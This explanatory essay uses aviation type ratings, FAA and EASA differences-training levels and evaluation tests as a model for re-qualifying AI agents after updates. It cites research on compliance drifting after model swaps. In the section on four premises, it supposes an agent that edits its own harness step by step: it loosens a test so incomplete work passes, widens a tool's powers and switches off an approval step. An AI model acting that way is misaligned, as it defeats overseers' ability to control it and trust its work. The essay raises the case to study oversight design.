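# Aircraft type ratings and differences training as a model for requalifying updated AI agents

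## Pilots, aircraft variants and AI agents that get updated

An airline pilot qualifies to fly one type of aircraft. When the airline buys a newer version of that aircraft, the pilot usually trains only on what differs, and the regulator decides how thorough that training must be. People who run AI agents now face a similar decision. An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and software that let it carry out tasks, such as answering customers or changing a company's code. Suppose a shop uses one to handle refunds. For six months an employee approved every refund before the agent paid it, found few mistakes, and then allowed the agent to pay small refunds alone. Now the supplier replaces the agent's model with a newer one. Someone at the shop must decide whether the agent keeps all of its freedom, loses it, or keeps some of it, subject to a test of what changed.

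### Type certificates and type ratings

An airline flight depends on two approvals with similar names. The first, a type certificate, is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it under federal rules published in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. The applicant submits the design, test reports and calculations. The FAA issues the certificate once it finds that the aircraft meets the rules on airworthiness, noise and emissions and that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. Legally, the design consists of drawings, specifications, information on materials and manufacturing processes, and any other data that would let the regulator judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. Manufacturers can therefore change a design and have the certificate amended. They need a new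 certificate only if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation.

A type rating is an endorsement on a pilot's certificate that permits flying a given type of aircraft. The US rule, in the eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, requires one for the pilot in command, who has final responsibility for the flight, of any large aircraft other than balloons and airships, any turbojet-powered aeroplane, any powered-lift aircraft (which takes off vertically and then flies on wings), and any other aircraft that the FAA singles out when it certifies the design. Getting the rating means taking a course and passing a flight test, according to *Getting an aircraft type rating* from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA).

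"Type" means different things in aircraft and pilot certification. For aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines a type as aircraft that are similar in design, and gives the DC-7 and DC-7C as an example. For pilots, a type is a make and basic model, including modifications that "do not change its handling or flight characteristics". A major engineering change may therefore leave a pilot's qualification unaffected, while a small change to how the aircraft responds to the controls may affect it.

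### Variants, training, checking and currency

A variant is a version of an aircraft that differs from another version of the same or a related type. One type rating often covers several variants, and a pilot who moves between them may need differences training, which is limited to what differs. Under US law, however, this training must match the full initial course by default. According to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the agency's guidance on pilot qualification for new and modified aircraft, an airline can leave out particular subjects or manoeuvres only if the FAA finds them unnecessary.

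Checks assess what a pilot knows and can do, and the FAA distinguishes three kinds. A full proficiency check measures the pilot against the complete published standards for the certificate. A partial proficiency check takes place on the variant and covers the relevant differences. A systems check covers the same differences through oral or written questions. CASA requires no flying test after differences training, and the training provider issues a certificate of completion.

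A pilot must also maintain currency, which is the experience required within a set period to operate an aircraft or its systems safely. The FAA describes a type rating as permanent, but skills fade, so a pilot can hold a valid rating and still lack the recent experience to use it. In Australia, a pilot must also have completed a flight review or proficiency check within the previous two years to keep using a rating.

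A cargo conversion shows why airlines do not retrain pilots from scratch for every variant. The FAA typically judges such conversions by analysis, without flight tests, as it does a higher passenger limit, a revised maximum weight, minor electronics upgrades and an engine change that requires no significant redesign of the flight controls. Analysis is enough if the change does not affect handling, does not significantly change systems or pilot procedures, and needs only the two lightest of the five grades of training, A to E, that regulators use. If a pilot moving from the passenger version of an airliner to the freighter had to take a full course, it would teach takeoffs, landings and engine failures again in an aeroplane that responds as the old one did. The airline would pay for simulator sessions on skills the pilot already has, and the few new things would get a small share of the time.

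### What an AI agent consists of, and how it changes

An agent is also an assembly of parts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and that act within an environment. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use the word "harness" for everything between the model and that environment, and divide it into eight components:

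- planning, which breaks a task into steps and decides when to stop
- context and memory, the information the model receives and what the agent retains between sessions
- tools, such as web search or access to a database
- standing instructions and procedures
- the sandbox, which sets technical limits on the files, networks and programs within reach
- permissions, which sort actions into automatic, needing approval, and forbidden
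- checks on the output, and logs of what the agent did
- the runtime, which handles retries, time limits and saved progress

A model's performance can depend heavily on these surroundings. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. A record of good work therefore covers only the combination of model and harness that produced it.

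Any of these parts can change while the agent keeps its name and its permissions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, configuration, memory, learned skills and harness, among others. The smallest change is a reworded instruction. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a personal health assistant whose developers might revise its instructions to encourage initiative or reduce repeated confirmations. The same revision can unintentionally alter how the assistant interprets requests from outside senders. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), coding agents received either the old or the new version of an instruction file, and the new version raised the rate at which they took a required action by 0.23 on average across four agents. The effect was intended, but it shows that changing text alone can have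 a large effect on behaviour.

An agent's tools change too, sometimes abruptly. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each release of five coding agents sends to its model. One release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding other tools. The next release, a day later, restored the 18 definitions.

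A new base model is at the far end of the range. Its effect depends on the agent that receives it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same change of model improved one coding agent more than twice as much as either of two others. Results from another company's agent are therefore a poor guide to how an upgrade will affect one's own. The operator may not have chosen the upgrade. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, reported that a model provider's update could make a whole system better or worse even when they had not changed their own code, prompts or tools.

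### Keeping all trust, or starting again

Earned autonomy is the freedom to act without approval that people give an agent because of its record. It is separate from ability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. In practice, users grant autonomy gradually. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Anyone who has reached 750 sessions has probably used many releases of the software, so the record behind their trust comes from more than one version.

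The simplest policy after an update is to load the same instructions and memories onto the new model and leave the permissions unchanged. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether behaviour survives such a swap. They gave three models the same persona, the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, and the same workplace rules. In each run they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, presented it with a case, and then pushed back on its decision. The initial answers from all three models committed to strong compliance in every run. After the pushback, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Two of the three possible swaps changed compliance by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, more than chance would explain.

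Those shifts look small, and the evidence for the 2.5-point one is thin because its confidence interval begins at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for running several comparisons. The models also came from three different developers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about moving to the next version of the same model. The larger shift is still serious when measured by failures. An operator who moved the agent from Gemma to GLM would have seen violations roughly double, from 2.9% to 6.2%, and asking the agent about its intentions would not have revealed the change. Telling the agent that its model had changed but its values had not made no significant difference either. Operators also cannot count on users to notice a decline. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

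Resetting trust to zero avoids these errors but creates others. People have to approve every action again, and they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. As a result, a reset can appear to restore oversight while providing little of it.

Frequent updates add to the problem. Paixão and colleagues counted 494 releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and August 2026, nearly one a day. Across all five agents, 29% of the steps from one release to the next changed the instructions or tools in the captured request. If Claude Code changed at that average rate, an operator who reset trust at each such change would do so about twice a week, and the agent would never finish its probation. Operators would also have a reason to put off updates, including those that repair faults. A reset also discards any evidence that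 still applies. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, swapping between GLM and DeepSeek changed compliance by only 0.7 points, no more than the variation between repeated runs of one model.

Delta requalification lies between these two policies. It means renewing trust in a changed system by testing only what changed. Feng and colleagues come close to it in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could void the certificate and require the developer to reapply, with a faster procedure for minor updates. The proposal does not set out how to tell a minor update from a major one, a distinction that aviation's grades of difference are designed to make for pilots.

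### Four premises

Delta requalification saves effort by skipping some tests. Its safety depends on four premises, any one of which could be false even if the other three are true.

1. The differences can be listed. An aircraft manufacturer can set the drawings of two variants side by side, and a developer can do the same with two versions of an instruction file. A new model comes with no comparable list of how its behaviour differs. Even for instructions and tools the documentation is patchy: Paixão and colleagues traced revisions in four open-source agents to 496 sets of code changes, and only 48% of these gave a reason for the revision itself.

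2. What is not listed is unchanged. The freighter pilot can skip lessons on landing because the aircraft lands as before. An airline that relies on an incomplete list will skip lessons its pilots need, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots were not told about a new flight-control function. For an agent, the premise requires that an edit aimed at one habit leave the other habits alone.

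3. The old record still counts. Six months of correct refunds are evidence about the old model in its harness. They support trust in the new model only so far as the two behave alike. A pilot who changes aircraft brings along the same memory and trained reflexes, and it is not obvious what plays that part when the model itself is replaced.

4. Small steps do not add up unnoticed. Each update may pass as minor when compared with the one before, while the agent drifts a long way from the version that earned the trust. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that can edit its own harness. It first loosens a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool the power to change files, and finally switches off the approval step that governed that tool. A reviewer who looked at each edit separately might not see that the agent had escaped most of its controls.

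## How regulators grade the difference between two aircraft

US differences training repeats the whole initial course except for the parts the FAA finds unnecessary, so a subject that nobody has examined stays in the course. Under the eCFR's *Differences training and related aircraft differences training*, the FAA makes these findings for ground subjects and flight manoeuvres, and also determines how many hours the training must take.

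To reach these findings consistently, the FAA follows Advisory Circular 120-53C, last revised in September 2025. The manufacturer lists the differences between two aircraft and proposes how thoroughly pilots should train on each one. A Flight Standardization Board then tests the proposal, usually by putting pilots through the proposed training. The board consists of FAA staff, normally led by an operations inspector who already works on the aircraft's certification. It can call on engineers, test pilots and specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment. The board decides which type rating the aircraft needs and sets the minimum training and checking for pilots moving from a related aircraft. The circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method, but FAA inspectors rely on the board's report when they approve an airline's training programme.

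### Listing the differences

The manufacturer first names a base aircraft, which is the reference for the comparison, and a candidate aircraft, which is the new or changed one. The choice of base affects the result, because a comparison with last year's version shows only the changes made since then, even if the model has changed a great deal since most pilots trained on it. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to choose a base that shows both the most significant differences and the changes accumulated over the model's design life.

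The manufacturer then fills in two differences tables. One covers design, such as the autopilot, the radios and the engine instruments. The other covers manoeuvres, from the preflight inspection to emergencies. For each difference, the manufacturer marks whether it changes a procedure and whether it affects flight characteristics, meaning the aerodynamic behaviour or performance that a pilot can perceive. The manufacturer also proposes a level from A to E for training and another for checking.

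A difference receives a level only if it affects flight safety or the knowledge, skills or abilities that a pilot needs. Other differences play no part in pilot qualification. A difference stays out of the tables until somebody adds it, which reverses the burden of proof in the regulation, where a subject stays in the course until the FAA removes it. The manufacturer writes the first draft of the tables. For a new version under an existing type certificate, the FAA asks the manufacturer to list the design features that might matter to pilots, with its judgement of their impact and the data behind that judgement. The FAA also asks for data on features the manufacturer judged to have no impact, but only "if any" exist. An omission from the first draft could therefore survive unless the board, a test pilot or a later commenter notices it. The 2025 edition calls for more disclosure about automatic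 flight-control systems, one of the reforms that followed the 737 MAX accidents.

Before testing starts, the two sides agree on the tests, the schedule, the qualifications of the participating pilots and how to interpret each possible outcome. If the manufacturer later changes anything in the agreement, the board chair must accept it again. This makes it harder for either side to redefine a pass after seeing the results.

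### Levels A to E

The FAA applies the same five letters to training and to checking. (Flight simulators have letter grades of their own, so a "Level D simulator" is a very realistic simulator and has no special link to Level D differences.)

| Level | Training | Example of a difference | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-instruction from a handout, bulletin or manual revision | A radio panel in a different place | None at the time; later routine checks should include the item |
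| B | Aided instruction, such as a lecture, video or computer tutorial | A new cockpit audio system | An oral or written test, or a computer self-test, on a task or system |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces individual systems | A different flight management system, the computer that handles the route | A hands-on check of particular systems or procedures on a suitable device |
| D | Practice on a device that pilots can fly in real time | A speedbrake that pilots can set to variable positions | A partial proficiency check in realistic, real-time scenarios |
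| E | Training in a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | A significant change in handling | Normally a full proficiency check in such a simulator or the aircraft |

The levels broadly follow what the pilot has to learn. Levels A and B cover knowledge, and Level C covers skills that a pilot can master one at a time, such as programming a new flight management system. At Level D the skills depend on one another, so practising them separately is not enough. A pilot using an unfamiliar speedbrake, for example, has to manage speed, descent and the rest of the flight together. Two aircraft can differ at Level D even if they handle the same way. In a 2007 Federal Register notice, the FAA cited the Boeing 767-400, whose flight deck, including displays and switch positions, differed at Level D from that of the 767-200 and -300.

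The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the FAA, criticised the agency in *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021) for defining Levels A and B by teaching method but Levels C and D by training device. Airlines and inspectors could then assume that the device the board happened to use was the only acceptable one. The committee suggested defining each level by the competence a pilot needs: basic knowledge, complex knowledge, independent skills, interrelated skills, and complex skills that a pilot must practise with realistic physical sensations and stress. The training provider would then choose a device. The 2025 circular kept the existing definitions.

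#### When a handout is enough

Level A needs particular care because nobody checks at the time whether the pilot has read the handout. The FAA assumes that pilots will understand the information and comply with it once they have it. It allows Level A for a new version of a component that the pilot already knows how to use, for a difference that is obvious in the cockpit, and for a change with little or no effect on procedures. In the last case, the change must also do no harm if the pilot never reads the information or forgets it. The FAA's example is a different engine mount that increases vibration during descent.

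The FAA's summary of the levels lists "No safety impact if information is not reviewed or is forgotten" as a condition of Level A and does not limit it to one kind of change. The safer reading is therefore that a handout is acceptable only where forgetting it would be harmless. Obvious differences can usually meet that condition because the pilot can see the information in the cockpit. One of the FAA's examples is a new exhaust temperature limit shown on a placard.

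ACT ARC wanted the FAA to drop this condition. It argued that a new limit in the flight manual may matter a great deal for safety and still be simple enough to learn by reading. The argument is sound about teaching, but it doesn't address the pilot who skips the page, and Level A checking gives the airline no prompt way to find that pilot. One remedy would be a handout combined with a written test, which the system permits because it grades training and checking separately. The FAA kept the condition in 2025.

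#### Separate grades for training and checking

The FAA writes the two grades as a pair, with training first. C/B means practice on a systems device followed by an oral or written test. The grades are minimums, so an airline may use a more advanced method than required, such as teaching a new flight management system in a full simulator, but not a simpler one.

Later checks on the differences are normally at the same level as the first. Some emergency procedures don't come up in every routine check, so the board can set a currency requirement for important ones to prevent pilots from passing repeated checks without practising them.

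#### Level E and a new type rating

If two versions of an aircraft share a type certificate and their training differences go no higher than Level D, the FAA gives them the same type rating. At Level E, it normally creates a separate one.

The exception concerns equipment such as a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's forward view. Pilots may need Level E training to use it, but adding the display does not necessarily make the aircraft a different type. ACT ARC considered this inconsistent and proposed that the FAA specify which simulator features the training needs instead of assigning Level E. Under the exception, the training level alone does not determine whether a pilot needs a new rating, so the board also has to consider why the training is so demanding.

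### Testing the proposal

The levels in the tables remain proposals until the board has evaluated them. Analysis may be enough for a minor change, such as the cargo conversion described earlier. Otherwise the board chooses from a set of standard tests, mainly based on how large a difference the manufacturer expects.

To compare two aircraft, the FAA wants pilots who are trained, experienced and current on the base aircraft and have had no training on the candidate. The board selects FAA employees and may add pilots from industry. It also considers what experience the pilots should lack, because someone who already knows the candidate is a poor guide to what a newcomer will find difficult. For airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, the group must include pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines that expect to fly the aircraft. The FAA sets no minimum number of pilots and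 instead agrees the number with the manufacturer according to the scope of the project. The board then uses expert judgement, with no set statistical margin, to assess the group's results against the agreed criteria.

#### T1: are the aircraft functionally equivalent?

The board uses T1 when the manufacturer expects nothing above Level B. Each pilot first takes a flight check in the base aircraft or its simulator, which gives the board that pilot's baseline. A second check, in the candidate aircraft, concentrates on the differences.

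If the pilots pass T1, the board assigns Level A or B, and the candidate receives the same type rating as the base aircraft or one in common with it. If they fail, the manufacturer generally must go on to T2 and T3, although it can ask for credit for the items the pilots passed. A manufacturer that expects larger differences can start with T2.

#### T2: does the candidate handle like the base aircraft?

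In T2, pilots fly selected normal and non-normal manoeuvres from a qualification check, first in the base aircraft and then in the candidate. They receive no training on the candidate. The board assesses whether they meet the required standard and how difficult they find the manoeuvres compared with the same ones in the base aircraft. A safety pilot from the manufacturer may read checklists and set up systems, but may not help with anything related to handling.

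The test is informative because the pilots get no training on the candidate aircraft beforehand. If they fly it well, their skill must have come from their earlier flying. A course before the test would make it impossible to tell transferred skill from recent instruction.

After a pass, the board can consider levels up to D and proceed to T3. A failure means that handling differs greatly in a critical phase of flight, or that many smaller differences together call for training in a simulator or the aircraft. The FAA then assigns Level E and a separate type rating. The manufacturer has to develop a course for T5, but it may still use the T2 data to argue for a shorter course for pilots who already fly the base aircraft.

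Not every T2 involves a flight. The board can use a simulator instead of the candidate aircraft, and its chair can decide by analysis when handling appears unchanged. Any further data the chair needs come from the FAA's certification engineers or the manufacturer's tests. Analysis saves effort when the answer really is obvious, but it also removes the chance for an untrained pilot to discover a difference the analysts missed.

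#### T3: does the proposed training work?

For T3, pilots take the manufacturer's proposed differences course and then a check, which may be full, partial or limited to systems. The board is assessing the course more than the pilots, and failing the check does not affect a pilot's own certificate.

In a second phase, called line-oriented flying, the same pilots fly in conditions like those of an airline flight, with ordinary routes, airports, weather and air traffic control. The board can include out-of-service equipment, examine mistakes that the differences might cause, and see how pilots cope with the total number of changes. It chooses scenarios based on how likely a failure is, how serious it would be and how soon pilots would notice and correct it. The FAA includes this phase because a check "only samples pilot knowledge and skills" in a highly structured setting. A pilot might operate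 a new system correctly when the examiner asks for it and still mishandle it on a busy approach. The circular's definitions leave line-oriented flying to the board's discretion, but its instructions for T3 make it an integral part of the test, which pilots must complete before the board first assigns levels.

A pass confirms the course and the proposed levels, up to D. If the pilots fail because the course was inadequate, the manufacturer can revise it and try again with different pilots, so that practice from the first attempt does not improve the results. The board may instead assign Level E if the necessary training is close to a full course, if Level D methods cannot teach what pilots need, or if pilots repeatedly fail at Level D for reasons beyond one person's poor performance.

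Regulators limit the levels a manufacturer can try after a failure, so that it cannot repeat tests at ever lower levels until it passes. After a failure at Level C, the manufacturer can change the system, the procedures or the training and try again at C or D. After a failure at Level D, it can try again only at D or E. It may propose a lower level later if the technology, aircraft design, training methods or training devices have changed.

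#### T4 and T5: currency, and complete courses

T4 deals with currency. A manufacturer, or anyone else who can supply the necessary aircraft or training device, may ask for less restrictive requirements than those in the board's report, for example because a simulator has become available since the board wrote it. The board designs a test around the request. A pass shows that the looser requirements are as safe as the existing ones, which otherwise stay in place. T4 does not cover takeoffs and landings, and credit for those falls under a sixth test, T6.

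The board uses T5 for a new aircraft whose manufacturer claims no credit for similarity to an older one, and for a candidate that has failed T2 or T3. Pilots take the complete course and a full proficiency check, followed by line-oriented flying where it applies. For an entirely new type rating, they may train in a simulator but must take the rating test in the aircraft. A pass validates the course, but if pilots fail, the manufacturer must change the training or checking, and a retest normally follows. If the candidate reached T5 by failing T3, the manufacturer can ask not to repeat the parts that pilots passed.

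One aircraft family can go through most of these routes. According to the FAA's *FSBR B737 Rev 19 Draft 1*, a draft board report on the Boeing 737, the board conducted a T5 in March 2017 for the initial course on the 737-8, the first version of the 737 MAX. That September it used T3 to evaluate a differences course from the 737-8 to the older 737-800, and T1 to compare the 737-8 with the 737-9. In February 2018 it analysed a freighter conversion of the 737-800, found it functionally equivalent to the passenger version and put it in the same group.

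### From individual differences to a grade for the pair

The 2025 circular includes sample differences tables for a move from one imaginary aircraft, YYY, to another, ZZZ. They contain nine differences:

| Difference in ZZZ | Affects flight characteristics | Changes a procedure | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch guidance for takeoff or go-around starts at 12° instead of 8° | No | No | A | A |
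| New audio system | No | Yes | B | A |
| Pilots tune radios through new management units | No | Yes | C | A |
| Pilots can view engine readings on either unit | No | Yes | C | C |
| Preflight inspection includes a tailskid | No | Yes | A | A |
| Optional use of automatic throttles for takeoff | No | Yes | C | C |
| Takeoff with the "flap 1" wing setting not approved | No | No | A | A |
| Optional alert when the autopilot reaches its limits | No | Yes | B | B |
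| Variable-position speedbrake | Yes | Yes | D | D |

Training and checking have separate grades, so in the radio row pilots must practise with the new units on a training device but are not checked on them at the time. The flap row is harder to reconcile with the rule for Level A. A pilot who forgot the flap difference might try to take off with an unapproved wing setting, which does not sound harmless unless a checklist or warning would catch the mistake.

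To grade the pair as a whole, the FAA takes the highest training level and the highest checking level and enters them in a master differences requirements table. The entry for the move from YYY to ZZZ is D/D only because of the speedbrake. Without that item, it would be C/C. The other rows keep their own levels, so pilots can still learn about the tailskid from a handout.

Taking the maximum prevents many trivial differences from diluting a serious one, but it ignores how many differences there are, so thirty items at Level B produce the same entry as one. The FAA gives no formula for the cumulative effect and relies on judgement instead. It warns that the number and size of the changes may together require more than Level D training even if no single change does, and the board can examine the total load on pilots during line-oriented flying.

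#### Direction, and the effect of several steps

The master table has a separate entry for each direction of transfer between two aircraft. The 2025 circular illustrates this with another, unrelated set of invented values: C/B from YYY to ZZZ, and B/C from ZZZ to YYY. Its predecessor, the FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016), used actual Boeing 737s. A pilot moving from a 737-300 without electronic flight instruments to the newer group that includes the 737-800 needed C/B, with D/C for the newer primary flight and navigation displays, which required practice in real time. In the opposite direction the entry was C/B, with no extra requirement for displays and so no real-time practice on the older instruments.

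That table also suggests that minor steps can add up. The FAA graded the move from the later version of the 737-200 to the 737-300 as C/C, subject to notes about particular systems and devices, and the move from the 737-300 to the 737-800 group as C/B, apart from the display requirement. It graded the direct move from the 737-200 to the newest group as D/D. The example is not perfectly clean, because the display requirement already raised part of the second step to D for training. But the checking grade was higher for the direct move than for either step, so looking at each step separately would have underestimated the total difference.

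#### How airlines use the result

An airline applies the master table to its own fleet. It chooses a base aircraft, typically the first one its pilots qualify on or the one it has the most of. It then writes its own requirements, which must meet the FAA's minimums, and submits them to an inspector for approval. If the airline modifies an aircraft itself, the inspector decides whether the change affects what pilots need to know or do. If it does, the airline should supply a description of the difference, an analysis of its effects and a training proposal, and the board may ask for some or all of the tests.

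Board reports change when new versions of an aircraft appear or problems emerge in service. Manufacturers, airlines, pilots' associations and others can comment on a draft before the FAA finalizes it. In November 2026, for example, the FAA's *FSBR CE-525 Rev 11, Textron Aviation Inc. 525, 525A, 525B, 525C* (2026) proposed adding a business jet, the CJ4 Gen3, to an existing report and changing the master table and the differences tables. The agency took comments until December 3.

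### Where the European procedure differs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same basic method, including Levels A to E and tests T1 to T6. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Flight Crew* (CS-FCD, 2021) adds a third grade for currency, so an entry of C/B/D means Level C training, Level B checking and Level D currency. At Level A, flying any version keeps a pilot current on all versions under the rating. At Level B, the pilot reviews written or recorded material about the differences. Level C requires recent use of a particular system, typically within 90 days, and Level D requires particular manoeuvres. At Level E, the pilot must generally meet the recent-experience rules in each aircraft separately. The FAA removed its currency levels from the circular in 2016, although its boards still make currency recommendations.

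EASA also states which results bind airlines and training organisations. For example, the type rating and the master table for variants are mandatory, while the outline of how long each part of the training should take is a recommendation.

EASA's conditions for Level A are looser than the FAA's. EASA normally limits Level A to new versions of familiar equipment and to differences that become obvious once someone points them out, but it does not require that forgetting the information be harmless. EASA also says head-up display training can fall within Level D, while the FAA may require Level E.

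In the European version of T3, a pass at Level C or D is normally valid only for moving from the base aircraft to the candidate. A manufacturer can request another evaluation to validate the opposite direction. Line-oriented flying after the T3 check is optional. If EASA leaves it out, the board's European counterpart has only the check to go on and may miss problems that appear when pilots have to use several unfamiliar systems during an ordinary flight.

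## What pilots may carry over between related aircraft, and what goes wrong

The grade for a pair of aircraft also determines how much of a pilot's record on one counts toward the other. Regulators may allow a shorter course or check, or let landings in one aircraft count as landings in the other. These credits are aviation's version of the premise that the old record still counts. Airlines have relied on them for decades, long enough to show where they work and where they fail.

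### Four arrangements that people confuse

Two of the arrangements concern the rating on a pilot's certificate, one is a course, and one is a way of drawing up a roster.

| Arrangement | What it is | Example | Does the pilot need another rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type rating | One rating for versions under a single type certificate | Passenger and cargo versions of the Boeing 737-800 | No |
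| Common type rating | A link between the ratings for two separately certificated aircraft of one maker | Boeing 757 and 767; Airbus A330 and A350 | In the US, a separate but related one; in Europe, no |
| Cross-crew qualification | A shortened course from one Airbus type to another | A320 to A330 or A380 | Yes |
| Mixed fleet flying | Flying two or more related aircraft in the same period, with credit between them | A330 and A340 in the same month | Depends on the pair |

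Although the 757 is a single-aisle aircraft and the 767 a twin-aisle, the training differences between them go no higher than Level D. FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007) classes the difference between the hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and 767-200 as Level B, which pilots can learn from a computer course. The FAA links type ratings like these only if the second aircraft passes either T1, the equivalence test, or both T2 and T3, which cover handling and training. EASA, the European regulator, doesn't need the link. According to a white paper by IATA, the airlines' trade association, it puts a single endorsement on the licence for any pair with differences up to Level D, whether or not the aircraft share a type certificate.

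Airbus coined the term "cross-crew qualification" for a 1991 evaluation of the A320 and A340, and neither the US nor the European rules use it. A pilot who takes such a course earns a new rating, as after a full course, but skips much of what the two aircraft share. The FAA validates these courses with a form of its T5 test, which first compares how the aircraft handle and then tries out the proposed training. Pilots in the trial still take a full proficiency check, so credit for what the aircraft share shortens the course but not the final examination.

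Mixed fleet flying means regularly flying more than one kind of aircraft. Neither a common type rating nor a cross-crew course requires it, since a pilot can hold the rating and fly only one of the two aircraft, or take the course and never go back to the old type. IATA also uses the term more loosely, for pilots who fly unrelated aircraft without any credit between them. A pilot could fly a small turboprop one day and a Boeing 747 the next, but would have to meet every requirement for each. This was so expensive that large airlines rarely put ordinary crews on two types until the mid-1990s, when credits between similar aircraft made it affordable. Learmount and Phelan reported in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?* that Cathay Pacific, an early adopter, had 55 complete crews qualified on both the twin-engined A330 and the four-engined A340.

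An IATA white paper says common-rating and cross-crew courses save 40 to 90% of the time a full type rating course takes. Its slides come from Airbus and its case study is about Airbus aircraft, so this is best treated as the manufacturer's own figure. If a full course took 25 working days, the shortened one would take 2.5 to 15. Airlines can also reduce supervised line flying, in which a newly qualified pilot carries passengers alongside a training captain, to as few as four flights. They may need more if the pilot is also new to long-haul flying or ocean crossings, as A320 pilots moving to the A330 often are, because similar cockpits don't prepare pilots for that work.

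### Which credits exist, and what T6 tests

Besides shorter courses, pilots can get credit between related aircraft for checks and for recent flying. An airline may alternate a pilot's regular checks between two aircraft. A differences check covers only what differs between them, so it does not change when the next regular check is due. A pilot who passes a differences check in May still has to take a regular check that is due in June.

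US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Common takeoff and landing credit lets those made in one aircraft count, fully or partly, for a related aircraft with a different type certificate. The FAA gave this credit to the A320, A330 and A340 because they handled alike. In 2007 it proposed a more specific test for the credit, T6, to replace the mixture of the T2 and T4 tests it had been using.

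In T6, pilots first take refresher training in the base aircraft. Then, with no training in the candidate aircraft, they fly it and make at least three takeoffs and landings without the autopilot. The board assesses how well they fly by hand from takeoff through the initial climb and during the approach and landing. In 2007 the FAA wanted applicants to show that the aircraft were alike across a set range of weights and balance and up to the strongest crosswind demonstrated. The current guidance only advises applicants to consider those factors when designing the test. A pass shows that giving the credit maintains an equivalent level of safety.

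The test is strict in that its pilots have never trained on the candidate aircraft, whereas an airline pilot who uses the credit has. But it is lenient about recent practice, because its pilots come straight from refresher training, while an airline pilot may have gone nearly three months without landing either aircraft.

T6 also covers only hand-flying near the ground, which leaves out most of what a pilot does. A pass doesn't show that a pilot who has spent two months in one aircraft still remembers the other's fuel system or engine-failure procedure. The landing credit therefore leaves other currency requirements in place. If two related aircraft need different actions after an engine failure, for example, the FAA's boards typically want pilots to practise or demonstrate the manoeuvre every six months. Airlines also set their own rules. Emirates, whose crews flew both the A330 and the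 A340, accepted three takeoffs and landings in either type within 90 days, if the pilot had flown each at least once.

### Negative transfer

Experience can also do harm when a habit learned on one system causes errors on another, which is called negative transfer. PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014) reproduces part of a 2005 study by Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens, in which they compare negative transfer to changing keyboards and finding an important key in a different place. The danger is greatest when the displays and the situation look the same, the right action is similar but not identical, and the old action has a very different effect on the new system.

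A nearly identical cockpit can be riskier than a plainly different one, because the familiar layout sets off old habits instead of making the pilot stop and look. Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes six business jets that the same pilots flew. Five had the glideslope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its descent path, on the left of the display instead of the standard right. In four of those five, the right side held an indicator of whether the aircraft was flying too fast or too slow. A pilot who looked there out of habit could mistake speed for height. The fifth had nothing on the right, which was probably safer because there was no pointer there to misread.

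Pilots who can see that a cockpit is different may still not notice that its automation behaves differently until it matters. The captain of Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after a low and slow approach, had flown the Airbus A320 for about a decade before he began training on the Boeing 777. Airbus and Boeing cockpits look very different, but their automatic throttles also follow different logic, and investigators looked into whether his training had prepared him for that.

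Pilots also tend to revert to old habits under pressure. In a passage of *Human Factors in Flight* that PRISM quotes, Frank Hawkins expected pilots of modern automated airliners to have little difficulty in routine operation and saw the risk in abnormal and emergency conditions. A long run of uneventful flights on two aircraft is therefore weak evidence of what a crew will do when an engine fails.

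### Lyall and Wickens's study of mixed fleet flying

Lyall and Wickens looked for negative transfer between two airliners from the same manufacturer. They analysed the differences and selected those most likely to cause trouble, including those affecting missed approaches, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, and engine failures. They also made the conditions harsher than normal service. An approved programme typically lets a pilot go about three months without flying one of the aircraft, but in the study's worst case, a pilot had to fly one type after six months of flying only the other, with no refresher training.

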